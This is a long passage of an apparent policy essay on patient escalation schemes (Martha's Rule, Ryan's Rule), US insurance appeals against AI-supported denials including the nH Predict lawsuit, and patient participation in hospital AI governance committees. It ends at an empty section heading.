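Martha Mills was 13 when she died in 2021, after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bike and developing sepsis in an English hospital. Staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes the scheme that followed. Staff must ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, relatives, carers and staff can also call for a rapid review by a different team if they think the patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

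Queensland has had a similar scheme, Ryan's Rule, since 2013. It is named after Ryan Saunders, a young child who died of a streptococcal infection. Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 1196* (2024) sets out its three steps, and Clinical Excellence Queensland's *Development of Ryan's Rule* explains that a statewide call centre contacts a senior clinician at the patient's hospital.

| | Martha's Rule, England | Ryan's Rule, Queensland |
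|---|---|---|
| Who may call | Patients, relatives, carers and staff | Patients, relatives, guardians and carers |
| Before calling | Speak to the care team | Speak to the nurse or doctor, then to the nurse in charge of the shift |
| Whom they call | The hospital's own dedicated number | One statewide number, 13 HEALTH |
| Who responds | A skilled clinician not directly responsible for the patient's ongoing care | A clinician at the hospital, who does or coordinates the review, by video or phone in some small facilities |
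| How fast | "Promptly", with no limit in minutes | Immediate transfer of the call, with no stated limit for the review |
| What may change | Tests, treatment or the place of care | Tests, treatment or the place of care |

Neither scheme lets relatives choose the treatment, and the reviewer may decide that nothing needs to change. NHS England's *Martha's Rule: core standards* requires the reviewer to consider the concern and clearly explain the outcome to whoever raised it. The English scheme is separate from second opinions.

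The NHS's standard contract requires hospital trusts to have all three parts of Martha's Rule in place by March 31, 2027. Hospitals are expected to extend it to emergency departments and to maternity and neonatal units by March 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026).

Nobody wrote these rules for AI, but they apply whatever tool informed the decision. A relative can call for an urgent review whether the nurse was reassured by a paper chart, a machine-learning score or a doctor's opinion. AI errors are so hard to contest because people may not know that software was involved, but a relative can call without knowing this.

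### When the score is reassuring and the family is not

Suppose Ruth's hospital is in England and uses the National Early Warning Score, which adds points for abnormal vital signs. A total of 5 normally leads to an urgent review, and 7 to an emergency response. At 10 pm Ruth scores 2, so her next check may not be until 2 am.

At 11 pm Ruth calls Miriam by her aunt's name and has to stop for breath mid-sentence. The nurse points to the low score and attributes the confusion to painkillers. Miriam phones the Martha's Rule number, and a critical care nurse arrives at 11:15 and measures everything again.

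| | At 10 pm | Points | At 11:15 pm | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, without extra oxygen | 95% | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 | 112 | 0 |
| Pulse | 94 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Alertness | Alert | 0 | Newly confused | 3 |
| Temperature | 37.4°C | 0 | 37.6°C | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | | 7 |

The nurse calls a doctor, who orders a scan and finds a blood clot in Ruth's lung. The 10 pm score was correct for the data it used, but the data were out of date. A much more sophisticated AI score based on the same data could have been wrong in the same way.

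The call helps only if the reviewer examines Ruth. A reviewer who opened the record, saw the score of 2 and reassured Miriam by phone would have repeated the error. If the new score had still been low, the reviewer would have needed to consider whether it was measuring the right things.

### What the calls have found

Patients, relatives and staff made 19,177 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026. NHS England has published outcomes for the 16,160 calls up to May 2026, 72% of which came from relatives and carers. Reviewers judged that 4,986 calls, or 31%, concerned acute deterioration. Of these, 2,965 led to changes in treatment, and in 664 of those the patient moved to a higher level of care or went to a specialist.

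Only some of those transfers were to intensive care. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) lists 200 of the first 574 as transfers to intensive care or high-dependency units, which provide the next level of care down. Many of the rest were referrals to specialists or moves to other hospitals.

NHS England also records whether the patient's early warning score would have prompted a review anyway. Between June 2025 and May 2026, it would not have done so for 82% of the calls about acute deterioration. This figure covers only cases where a call was still necessary. When a score is high, staff usually respond and the family has no reason to call, so the figure is not the share of all deteriorating patients that the score misses.

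A more useful measure is how often a call led to better-targeted care that the score would not have prompted. From June 2025 to March 2026, 1,248 of 9,267 calls (about one in seven) led to a transfer or another change in treatment for a deteriorating patient whose last score was too low to trigger a review.

NHS England says early evidence suggests that the scheme saves lives. This is plausible, but the figures have no comparison group. Some of these patients would have received the same antibiotic or scan a few hours later, and nobody knows how many would have died waiting. The figures also mostly concern a simple points score, so a good machine-learning score might leave fewer patients for relatives to find.

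Queensland recorded 2,355 Ryan's Rule calls in 2023, up from 1,014 in 2018. The parliamentary answer that gives these figures doesn't include outcomes, so the increase could reflect better awareness, worse care or both.

### Caregivers' concern and vital signs

People who call a helpline are unusually worried or unusually confident, so staff have to ask everyone to find out what concern means in general. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study from *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* that did this at a Melbourne hospital. For 26 months, staff were told to ask the adult with each child, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each set of vital signs taken after the initial assessment.

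The researchers analysed nearly 190,000 answers about more than 24,000 children. Caregivers expressed concern in only 4.7% of answers, though about a fifth of the children had a caregiver who did so at least once. Of the children whose caregivers were concerned, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, a review on the children's medicine website Don't Forget the Bubbles, reports that concern was associated with 72% higher odds of intensive care after adjustment for vital signs, age and other factors. No single abnormal vital sign had as strong an association.

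Among children with both a worried caregiver and abnormal vital signs, the caregiver's concern was recorded before the vital signs became abnormal in 19%, typically by more than seven hours.

The study does not show that parents could replace monitoring. Its percentages imply that about half of the children who went to intensive care had caregivers who never reported concern. Staff recorded caregivers' answers for only a third of eligible visits, and they may have asked more often when a child looked ill. Doctors also knew about the concerns, and this may have influenced some decisions to admit a child to intensive care.

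Still, the question takes little time to ask and adds information that vital signs lack. Hoffman reports in *Is a parent's instinct more powerful than objective metrics?* that New South Wales now requires staff in public hospitals to ask it about babies and children when they check vital signs, at least every four hours, and during ward rounds, handovers and medical reviews. In the Melbourne study, a nurse and doctor reviewed concerns about deterioration within half an hour. England could adopt a similar time limit for Martha's Rule, so that families and regulators could tell when a hospital was too slow.

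Asking also puts the concern on record. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* describes 2019 interviews with relatives, staff and 12 patients who had become seriously ill in hospital. Only one patient's case notes mentioned a relative's concern, and software that relies on the notes cannot take unrecorded concerns into account.

### False calls and staff workload

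Most Martha's Rule calls do not concern a deteriorating patient. Up to March 2026, reviewers found acute deterioration in 60% of calls from staff, 29% of those from relatives and 20% of those from patients. Relatives called far more often than staff, so they still identified more than twice as many deteriorating patients.

Many of the other calls were still useful. Up to May 2026, 4,208 dealt with clinical problems such as delayed medicines or tests, and 4,107 with communication or plans for leaving hospital. Only about 18% of all calls concerned neither these issues nor acute deterioration. Hospitals carried out roughly five or six reviews for each change in a deteriorating patient's treatment, compared with 15 reviews per corrected error in the earlier invented example.

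The workload also seems manageable so far. The 1,678 calls in July 2026 came from 221 hospital sites, so the average site received one about every four days. If each review took an hour, the average site would spend less than eight hours a month on reviews. A trial in seven trusts' emergency departments needed no extra clinical staff, but it involved only 69 calls.

Demand could grow quickly, since monthly calls rose by 42% between March and July. The Intensive Care Society and two critical care nursing networks support the scheme but say it needs proper resources to succeed. Critical care outreach nurses often do the reviews, and they may have to leave another sick patient to answer a call. Hospitals can reduce this burden by having someone else handle calls about discharge or lost property, but that person must be able to recognise an emergency.

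Discouraging mistaken calls would be riskier than accepting them. A relative who fears annoying the staff may wait until the danger is obvious, when the call is least useful. In *Ryan's Rule*, Queensland Health tells families that asking for a review will not affect the patient's care.

### Patients without relatives

A scheme that depends on visitors gives less protection to patients without visitors. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) summarises an evaluation that found barriers for isolated people, young people without a guardian, and patients with dementia, disabilities or language difficulties. In the researchers' survey of 2,047 people, only 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, and those with higher education were four times as likely to know about it.

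Young patients also seem to depend on adults to call for help. None of the 323 calls about acute deterioration in patients aged 18 or under came from the patient.

The daily question about how patients feel helps fill this gap because staff ask it whether or not anyone visits. Between June 2025 and March 2026 it prompted 448 of the calls about acute deterioration, and 80% of those led to a transfer or another change in treatment. If a patient with dementia or a learning disability has no one to help them answer, a member of staff can act as their advocate and may need to ask a care home what the patient is normally like.

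English law provides an independent advocate for serious treatment decisions when an adult lacks capacity and has no family or friends to consult. The advocate represents the patient but does not make the decision. These patients are the best candidates for AI that predicts their wishes, because they may have no relative whose knowledge it would displace. But a patient with no close contacts may have left little for the AI to learn from, and the advocate would need to be able to challenge its prediction.

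Mills and colleagues suggest studying whether early warning systems should include caregivers' concern. Including it could help a system respond sooner when a family is worried, but the system could also count the absence of concern as reassuring. If a patient had no visitors, the software would have to record that no caregiver was available to ask.

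## Appeals against insurers' AI-supported denials

A hospital may recommend weeks of nursing care for Ruth after her blood clot, but she probably won't get it if her insurer refuses to pay. Few patients could afford a long stay themselves, so a coverage decision often determines whether a patient gets care. Patients in the US have a formal right to take many of these refusals to a reviewer outside the insurance company, whose decision binds the insurer, whereas Samuel had no comparable right when he contested his diagnosis.

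Insurers often decide whether to cover a treatment before it starts, a process called prior authorisation. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research group KFF, examines the private plans that 33 million mostly older Americans use instead of government-run Medicare. Nearly all members need prior authorisation for some services, usually expensive ones such as chemotherapy and nursing-facility stays.

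### From denial to binding review

An appeal starts with a written denial, which must explain how to challenge it. The patient, or a doctor acting for them, first asks the insurer to reconsider. Someone other than the original decision maker must review the case, with suitable medical expertise if the denial rested on medical judgement. If the insurer upholds the denial, an outside reviewer can examine the case. The table shows the usual rules for private plans, including those sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, and for Medicare Advantage.

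| | Marketplace and most employer plans | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Time to appeal to the insurer | 180 days | 65 days |
| Insurer's deadline | 30 days before care, 60 days after it, 72 hours if urgent | 30 days for care, 60 days for payment, 72 hours if urgent |
| How the case reaches an outside reviewer | The patient asks within four months, usually in disputes over medical judgement | The insurer must forward any denial it upholds |
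| Outside reviewer | An independent review organisation | A contractor that works for Medicare |
| Reviewer's deadline | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent | The same as the insurer's |
| Does the decision bind the insurer? | Yes | Yes |
| Further steps for the patient | Sometimes a court | A Medicare judge, the Medicare Appeals Council, then a federal court |

Medicare Advantage patients can use a faster appeal when their insurer stops paying for a nursing-facility stay. If coverage ends on a Thursday, for example, the patient must get a notice by Tuesday, and the patient or a representative has until noon on Wednesday to call an outside reviewer. The reviewer normally decides by the end of the day after it receives the records. The insurer must keep paying if the patient wins, but a patient who stayed in the facility and loses may owe the cost of the extra days.

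Ruth has to decide whether to appeal before she knows exactly why her coverage is ending, because the insurer owes her a detailed explanation only if she appeals (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, 2026).

### How nH Predict can affect a denial

UnitedHealth submitted that memorandum in a lawsuit over nH Predict, the tool that estimates how long patients will need nursing-facility care. According to the lawsuit, the tool draws on a database of six million patients and on the patient's own diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function (Medical Economics' *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). It also estimates how much therapy patients will need, how far they will recover and where similar patients went afterwards.

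According to UnitedHealth Group, about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, review continuing stays for its subsidiary naviHealth. They use nH Predict to help set the date of a patient's next review. On that date the coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to one of about 122 doctors. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and the company says they don't rely on nH Predict to do so.

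nH Predict could affect who is denied care even if the doctor who issues the denial never looks at its prediction. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but the tool estimates a stay of 14 days for one and 24 for the other. If coordinators schedule reviews to match these estimates, the first patient could lose coverage ten days earlier. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the review dates using their own clinical judgement.

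An investigation by the news outlet STAT suggests that they had little freedom. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. This would leave almost no room for judgement if the goal applied to each patient, but more if it applied to the average across many patients.

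### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. The two sides disagree about nearly everything in his case, but UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) accepts that he was having physical therapy in early July, that others appealed on his behalf after the denial, and that the insurer did not cover his later care.

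| | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth replies | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who denies care | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Only doctors, who assess each case individually | Nothing yet |
| How often the tool is wrong | 90% of the time | Denies this | Nothing yet |
| Why the company kept using it | It knew that only about 0.2% of members would appeal | Denies this | Nothing yet |
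| What members lost | They overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review | Denies this, and says the law bars challenges to premiums filed with a regulator | The company may raise this defence |

The 90% and 0.2% figures come from the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023). According to Healthcare Dive, the suit alleges that more than 90% of the nH Predict denials that patients appealed were overturned. This allegation concerns only appealed denials, and no court has found that the tool has a 90% error rate.

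The case may never establish how accurate nH Predict is. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court could therefore rule for either side without deciding whether any denial was medically wrong.

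In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose and use of its nH Predict tool and the savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also covers the work of the company's internal AI review board, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. It cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suspicious, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the tool may not have caused the increase.

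The court has not yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent all affected members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until December 31, 2026 to request this and called for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may have changed, because in September the judge gave the plaintiffs another month to submit expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order later that month.

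### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, KFF reports. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. Appeals therefore overturned about 9% of all denials, fully or partly. These figures do not separate denials that involved AI from the rest.

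The share of appeals that succeed can differ widely from the share of denials that are wrong, because people do not appeal at random. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 200 of them wrong. Patients appeal 93 of the wrong denials and 22 of the sound ones, and reviewers judge every case correctly. The appeal rate is then 11.5% and the success rate 81%, as in KFF's data, although only 20% of the denials were wrong. Both rates would be the same if 700 of the denials had been wrong and patients had still appealed 93 wrong denials and 22 sound ones.

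The lawsuit's figures are even weaker evidence about the average denial. If patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, nobody has examined the other 9,980. Some patients who didn't appeal may have accepted a correct decision, while others may have been too ill to challenge a wrong one.

A successful appeal also does not always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. A regulator could get a much better estimate of how often denials are mistaken by having independent clinicians review a random sample, including denials that nobody appealed. It could then compare denials that involved AI with the rest.

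Denial rates can also mislead because insurers receive different numbers of requests per member. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, the highest share among the large insurers KFF compared, while Elevance denied 4.2%. UnitedHealth received about one request per member and Elevance about three, so both issued roughly 13 denials per 100 members, as did Humana.

Appeals are much rarer and less successful in marketplace plans. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that members appealed fewer than 1% of about 85 million denied in-network claims, and that insurers upheld about two-thirds of the denials they reconsidered. These claims are for care patients have already received, and only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity. Many other reasons were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information,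 so a low appeal rate is less worrying here than it would be for refused chemotherapy.

Still, very few cases reach an outside reviewer. Marketplace members requested external review of at least 5,881 denials, about 4% of those that insurers had upheld. One reason may be that many patients don't know they can request a review. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert.

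### WISeR and the laws on AI denials

Government-run Medicare used to require prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026 it launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot is testing whether AI and similar technology can help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and electrical nerve stimulators.

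Private companies carry out the reviews, but only a clinician can refuse a request. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse more. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, but can formally appeal only after providing the treatment and having the claim denied. Patients who are afraid of the bill may decline the treatment, which leaves no denied claim to appeal.

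Medicare should publish appeal results for WISeR separately. In 2022, the latest year for which KFF could find comparable figures, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in government-run Medicare and won 28.7% of those appeals. Medicare's reports for the next two years combine these appeals with others. If Medicare reported WISeR appeals the same way, it would be hard to tell how often WISeR's denials are overturned.

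Several states require a person to be involved in denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans from basing decisions about medical necessity solely on AI, Mondaq reports. Maryland has similar requirements, and Arizona, Connecticut, Nebraska and Texas have passed or are implementing comparable laws. But federal law largely keeps state insurance rules from applying to Medicare Advantage and to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. These employers' plans cover most insured Americans under 65.

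A human decision maker may also add little protection. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the software behind these denials was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI. A doctor who spends about a second on a claim is not meaningfully reviewing it, whether or not the software that flagged it uses AI.

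Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Doctors Not AI Act in the House of Representatives on September 1, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would require a licensed clinician with relevant expertise to assess the patient's case independently before an insurer could deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers would also have to record any use of AI and tell patients whether it contributed to a denial. UnitedHealth says that doctors already make all its denials, so the disclosure requirement might change more for its members than the clinician requirement. A patient who knew that a prediction had set the review date could ask the outside reviewer to check whether the patient had recovered by then.

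### AI-written appeals

Patients can also use AI to appeal denials. A chatbot can compare a denial letter with the insurer's published criteria, identify a missing test result and draft an appeal in minutes. This could greatly help someone who is ill or has never written a formal complaint. The patient still has to check the draft, because an invented symptom or study could discredit a good case.

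There is little evidence on how well AI-written appeals work. Claimable, a US company that sells them, has reported that around 80% of its appeals succeed. That is about the same as the overall success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage, and the company can choose which treatments to support. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing AI-written appeals with those that patients or doctors write.

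If AI makes appealing easy, a lower success rate might be a good sign. Suppose that in the earlier example with 200 wrong denials, patients now appeal 180 of them along with 320 correct ones. The success rate falls from 81% to 36%, but reviewers correct nearly twice as many errors. They also have more than four times as many cases to examine, and insurers may respond by having AI reject the appeals. That would make it even more important to have an outside reviewer with time to read the medical record.

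### Applying this to other decisions

Coverage appeals show that a binding outside review can work on a short deadline without the patient having to understand the software. But most people don't use their right to appeal, even when they get a letter explaining that coverage was denied and how to challenge the decision. A patient whose cancer the software missed gets a reassuring letter instead, so an even smaller share of the people who need a right to contest a diagnosis would probably use it.

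Automatic forwarding would help with part of this problem. In marketplace plans, only about 4% of the denials that insurers uphold go to an outside reviewer, while Medicare Advantage insurers must forward all of them. A hospital could adopt the same rule for serious diagnoses. If Samuel's clinic rejected his challenge, it would have to send his case to an outside dermatologist without waiting for him to ask again.

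## Patients on the committees that approve and monitor AI

Samuel could contest his diagnosis only after the clinic had started using the skin software. Whoever approved it could have asked beforehand how well it worked on darker skin. In many US hospitals, an AI committee decides which tools staff may use and on what conditions. A lay member, who serves as a patient or citizen rather than as a professional, could influence choices that affect everyone the software assesses.

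### From proposal to withdrawal

Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* describes how one such committee works. The co-chairs meet the people who want a tool and check that it fills a real need, that the hospital doesn't already have something similar, and that there are good data for testing it. The committee can then have the tool run in the background for six months to test its predictions before anyone acts on them. Afterwards, the committee decides whether the tool is suitable for clinical use.

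The charter has no procedure for withdrawing a tool. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), covers the later stages: a small pilot, wider use, and audits to decide whether to keep, change or retire the tool. CHAI is a US group whose members include health systems, companies and patient organisations.

The table shows what a lay member could do at each stage if Samuel's clinic had a committee like this.

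| Stage | What the committee does | What a lay member could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Decides whether the software solves a real problem | Point out that patients mostly struggle to get an appointment, which the software may not change |
| Assessment | Tests accuracy and looks for bias | Ask for results on darker skin, and for a draft of what patients will be told |
| Approval | Endorses the software, defers it or sets conditions | Propose that a doctor examine any patch that a patient says is growing |
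| Monitoring | Tracks accuracy and incidents | Bring in complaints, and ask who has refused the software and why |
| Withdrawal | Suspends or retires the software | Request a suspension, and ask whether the clinic will contact patients who had reassuring results |

Little of this requires technical knowledge. The American Hospital Association describes a small Vermont hospital that asks whether each tool solves an actual problem, who owns it and what happens if it fails. Patients can also notice problems outside the software. Price and Von Raesfeld point out in *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors* that AI may detect a risk in minutes while the patient waits weeks for a clinician to respond. They want patients to help set alert thresholds and response times.

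Monitoring is harder for lay members. Joyce, Economou and Silcox note in *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) that patients and families often detect harm early, but that clinical AI is largely invisible to them. A lay member may therefore have few complaints about the software to bring to the committee.

### How many committees include patients

Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that in a 2025 survey of US health systems, 70% of finance chiefs said they had some process for governing AI, but only 18% of the systems had mature AI programmes. According to CHAI's July 2026 figures, 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI, and fewer than 30% have a formal framework for governing it. The two governance figures are compatible because "some process" could be as little as an occasional meeting.

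No survey seems to have counted how many hospital AI committees include patients. The closest is *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, a survey of 36 US clinical research centres, 21 of which also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders took part in decisions about generative AI at 94.4% of the centres, while patients and community representatives took part significantly less often. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) say in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* that US healthcare organisations largely exclude patients from governing AI.

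Experts have often recommended including patients on the committees that oversee AI. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, reports that several published frameworks recommend a committee that includes patients. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, recommends that every institution have such a committee.

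The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, could turn this advice into a requirement but has not done so. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025, says that a hospital's AI team "could include" people who reflect the needs of affected groups, such as staff, providers, patients and caregivers. A hospital could follow this guidance by appointing a nurse, without including any patients. Hospitals need accreditation to bill insurers, but as of April 2026 the guidance was not part of the accreditation requirements, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). The guidance could still affect hospitals' legal liability.

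The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, but it does not certify individual tools (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). More than 150 health AI leaders helped write the accompanying playbooks, according to CHAI (2026). CHAI's outline of the playbooks lists decision rights under organisational structure. It mentions patient and family advisory councils, which usually advise a hospital on its services, under education and feedback.

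### Patients who advise

Stanford Health Care in California has one of the best-documented arrangements. Its HEAL-AI lab assesses the ethics of proposed AI tools, usually within 30 days. Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process* says that the team interviews eight to ten developers, clinicians and patients about each tool and also holds a patient focus group. The team asks patients, among other things, how to balance false alarms against missed cases, which is the value judgement behind an alarm threshold. Members of the patient panel and a group of ethics experts then review the draft report. The final version goes to an executive committee, which decides whether to use the tool.

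Stanford Law School's *Engaging patients in AI governance* (2026) says the lab recruited 14 patients, while Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* lists ten. They are trained in the basics of AI and paid for their time. Before each focus group, the four participating patients get a plain-English description of the tool, including what the team knows about its performance.

Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* cites a news report that patients were reshaping decisions about alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. This is plausible, because someone who has been woken at 4 am for a blood test may judge its benefits differently from a data scientist. Mello and colleagues, who include two of the panel's patients, write that its members have given useful advice without delaying assessments.

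The lab also says its assessments sometimes help the hospital reject a tool. But it doesn't attribute any rejection to the patients, and no published case seems to show that patient members stopped a deployment, at Stanford or elsewhere. The favourable accounts come mainly from people who run the panel or sit on it. The lab has published reports on three tools, including an AI scribe, according to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Resources*. The patients' influence would be much easier to judge if the lab published what they recommended on each tool and how the hospital responded.

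The Mayo Clinic has a standing board of patients and community members that advises its leaders on AI. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* explains that researchers, clinicians and administrators can present projects to the board, which has developed its own framework for evaluating them. But if staff choose what to present, the board may never see the tools that would worry it most. A hospital could address this by using CHAI's risk tool, which gives software a higher rating the more directly it affects patients, and automatically sending the board everything above a certain rating. Software that affects access to care, such as the tool that sorted Ruth's referral, gets at least a medium rating on this measure.

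### From advice to a vote

Understanding Patient Data, a British group, suggests a good test of whether patients have real power, which is to look at what a developer does when patients think its product is a terrible idea. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* makes a similar point about hospitals. It distinguishes patients who help design a system from those who help oversee it in use, and argues that their contributions remain only advisory unless there is a defined way for them to influence decisions.

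The Light Collective, the patient-led group that Andrea Downing co-founded, wants patients to help write the rules for AI in health care. This "patient-led governance" is one of seven rights it published in 2024. Downing told Tradeoffs that some early initiatives had refused to give the group a seat, though others later welcomed it. She said the group would succeed if the rights became legally binding or standard practice. Price and Von Raesfeld, who is also from the Light Collective, call for fully paid patient members with "genuine voting power".

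Voting members have more power on some committees than on others. NRC Health's *AI Task Force Charter Template* (2024) gives at least one patient or patient advocate a seat, but the task force can only make recommendations to the health system's leaders. The charter of Michigan Medicine's committee lists no patient, and the hospital's patient experience office attends only as a guest. A single patient with a vote could block a tool there, because every voting member present must agree before the committee endorses it.

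| Arrangement | Patients' role | Their power |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Health Care | Panel discusses tools and comments on draft reports | Advice |
| Mayo Clinic | Board comments on projects that staff present | Advice |
| NRC Health's template | At least one seat on a task force | A share in recommendations |
| Michigan Medicine | No seat listed | None |
| Price and Von Raesfeld's proposal | Paid members of the team | Vote |
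| Michigan's rules, if a patient had a voting seat | Member of the committee | Veto over endorsement when present |

It would be reasonable to give patients two or three votes on a committee that decides by majority, and to require the committee to answer their written objections before it approves a tool. A veto for one patient would be hard to justify, because that patient could deprive thousands of others of a useful tool.

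Lay members also need time and information to use their votes well. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners*, a study of a Québec hospital's steering committee, notes that patients' influence depends partly on clear roles, access to information and decision-making authority. Michigan's committee meets for 90 minutes a month, with extra work between meetings. Unpaid patients may lose wages to do this work, which salaried managers do as part of their jobs.

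Paying lay members lets more people take part but can make them reluctant to criticise the hospital that pays them, and they may also depend on it for their care. Stanford recruits its panel from the hospital's existing programme for patient volunteers, which probably attracts people who are fairly comfortable working with the hospital. Fixed terms would help members stay independent, as would having someone outside the AI programme choose and pay them. Members with ties to a vendor should declare them and stay out of decisions about its products.

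### The impact assessment for NHS images

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, proposed involving the public earlier, when a developer asks for the data to build a system. The NHS was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, which would give researchers and companies access to a large collection of scans. Under the proposal, applicants would have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured account of whom their system could help or harm. Suppose that a company wants mammograms to train screening software:

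1. The company fills in a template. It describes the software's purpose, who will use it and whom it will affect, then sets out possible harms and how it would reduce them. It might write that the software could miss cancers in dense breast tissue.
2. The platform's data access committee decides which applications go forward.
3. The company presents its project at a workshop, where a panel of patients and members of the public discusses the benefits and harms. Someone like Ruth, who has missed two rounds of screening, might ask how the software performs without earlier scans for comparison.
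4. The company revises its assessment in light of the workshop. It might add a test on women with no earlier scans.
5. The data access committee grants or refuses access, considering the risks and whether the company has dealt with them adequately.
6. The platform publishes the assessment.
7. The company revisits the assessment over time and when the system changes significantly.

The panel would have no vote on access, but the company would have to respond to the panel's concerns before the committee decided. The committee controls access to scans the company needs, so it can insist on better answers. Its leverage falls once the company has trained its software, and it has none over companies that get their scans elsewhere. Hospitals would still need their own committees to check how the finished product works with their patients.

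The government announced in 2022 that the NHS would pilot the assessment. The imaging platform does not seem to have opened to applicants as planned, and nobody seems to have published a completed assessment from it. The proposal is detailed and sensible, but there is no evidence that a public panel would have changed who got the data.

### Lay members of research ethics committees

Research ethics committees, which decide whether studies on people may go ahead, have included lay members for decades. The law gives these members a much firmer position than lay members have on any hospital AI committee described above.

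Federal rules require US research ethics committees, called institutional review boards, to have at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other connection to the institution. The same person can meet both conditions. When the full board meets, it cannot approve a study without a non-scientist present. Members with a conflict of interest may not take part in the review, except to provide information. The hospital's leaders can stop a study the board has approved but cannot overturn a rejection.

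The UK has long required at least a third of the members of its research ethics committees to be lay people. EU law requires at least one lay person to take part in assessing a clinical trial.

A formal vote has not given lay members equal influence. In a 2012 analysis of recorded board meetings at leading US medical centres, Lidz and colleagues found that community members played a smaller part in reviewing studies than other members did. In interviews that Sengupta and Lo published in 2003, most non-scientist and unaffiliated members described their experience as positive, but some felt that the scientists did not respect them. Neither study could show whether lay members made research safer, because that would require comparing similar boards with and without them.

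Lay members may have an effect even if they speak less than other members. A researcher who knows that a non-scientist will read the consent form may write it more clearly, which wouldn't show up in a recording of the meeting. But the evidence that lay members speak less is a good reason to give them specific tasks. For example, a hospital could have a lay member lead the discussion of what patients will be told about each tool, and require one to be present for every vote.

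These protections seldom apply to AI in ordinary care, because routine use of a tool usually doesn't count as research. A US hospital that tests an early warning score in a study of 500 patients may need approval from a board that includes a non-scientist, but it can then introduce the same score on every ward without consulting any lay person.

### A community power to suspend AI

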